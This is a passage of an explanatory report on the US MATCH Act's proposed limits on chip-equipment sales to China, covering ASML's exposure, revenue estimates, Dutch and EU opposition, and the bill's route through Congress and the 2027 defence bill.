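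The Select Committee had already tried to answer ASML's argument. It wrote that China made home-grown equipment a national priority long before the controls, and that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can absorb. They raised their share of the Chinese market from 6% in 2020 to 14% in 2023, mainly outside lithography. In lithography, the committee found a prototype DUV machine in testing at SMIC but no commercially viable one. This suggests that money is not the main constraint. But ASML's argument is also about customers. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to use an inferior local machine and help its maker improve it. If ASML is barred from selling to that factory, the local maker gains a buyer and a chance to learn from the machine's use there. Neither side has shown how many years that would save Chinese toolmakers, and the case for the bill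 depends heavily on the answer.

*ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) estimated that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. The Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) cited a JPMorgan estimate that the controls would reduce ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10%. The figures are compatible because the first seems to include nearly all of ASML's sales in China, while some of that business could survive or move elsewhere.

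The Dutch government had lobbied against the bill since June, and in November members of parliament backed the government. On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls and that he opposed unilateral measures with effects outside the country imposing them. A week later the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). These remarks fit what the Dutch government had been saying all year, although Chinese state media have an interest in a quarrel between Washington and its allies.

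Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden sided with the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report. Germany has a direct interest because ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also insisted that European controls work and that there is no leakage. Leakage had been a sensitive subject since June, when Washington suggested that an EUV machine had reached China, a claim ASML denied.

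Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. A senior European official quoted by 葉 said the White House had described the bill as simply an initiative of Congress.

### The defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to BillTrack50. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* described a version narrower than the original that still restricted sales of ASML's immersion machines throughout China. The duties on allies could therefore differ from those in the bills as introduced.

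Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. In July a press report reposted by Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), said that an amendment to the Senate's defence bill would include it. By late August it was in the Senate version, and three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep it in the final law, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026).

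葉 reported that, as of 5 December 2026, Congress was trying to add the MATCH Act to the 2027 defence bill and hoped to hold the final vote before the holiday recess. If the act became law on 31 December with its original timetable, allies would have until 30 May 2027 to comply, or until 28 August with the full extension.
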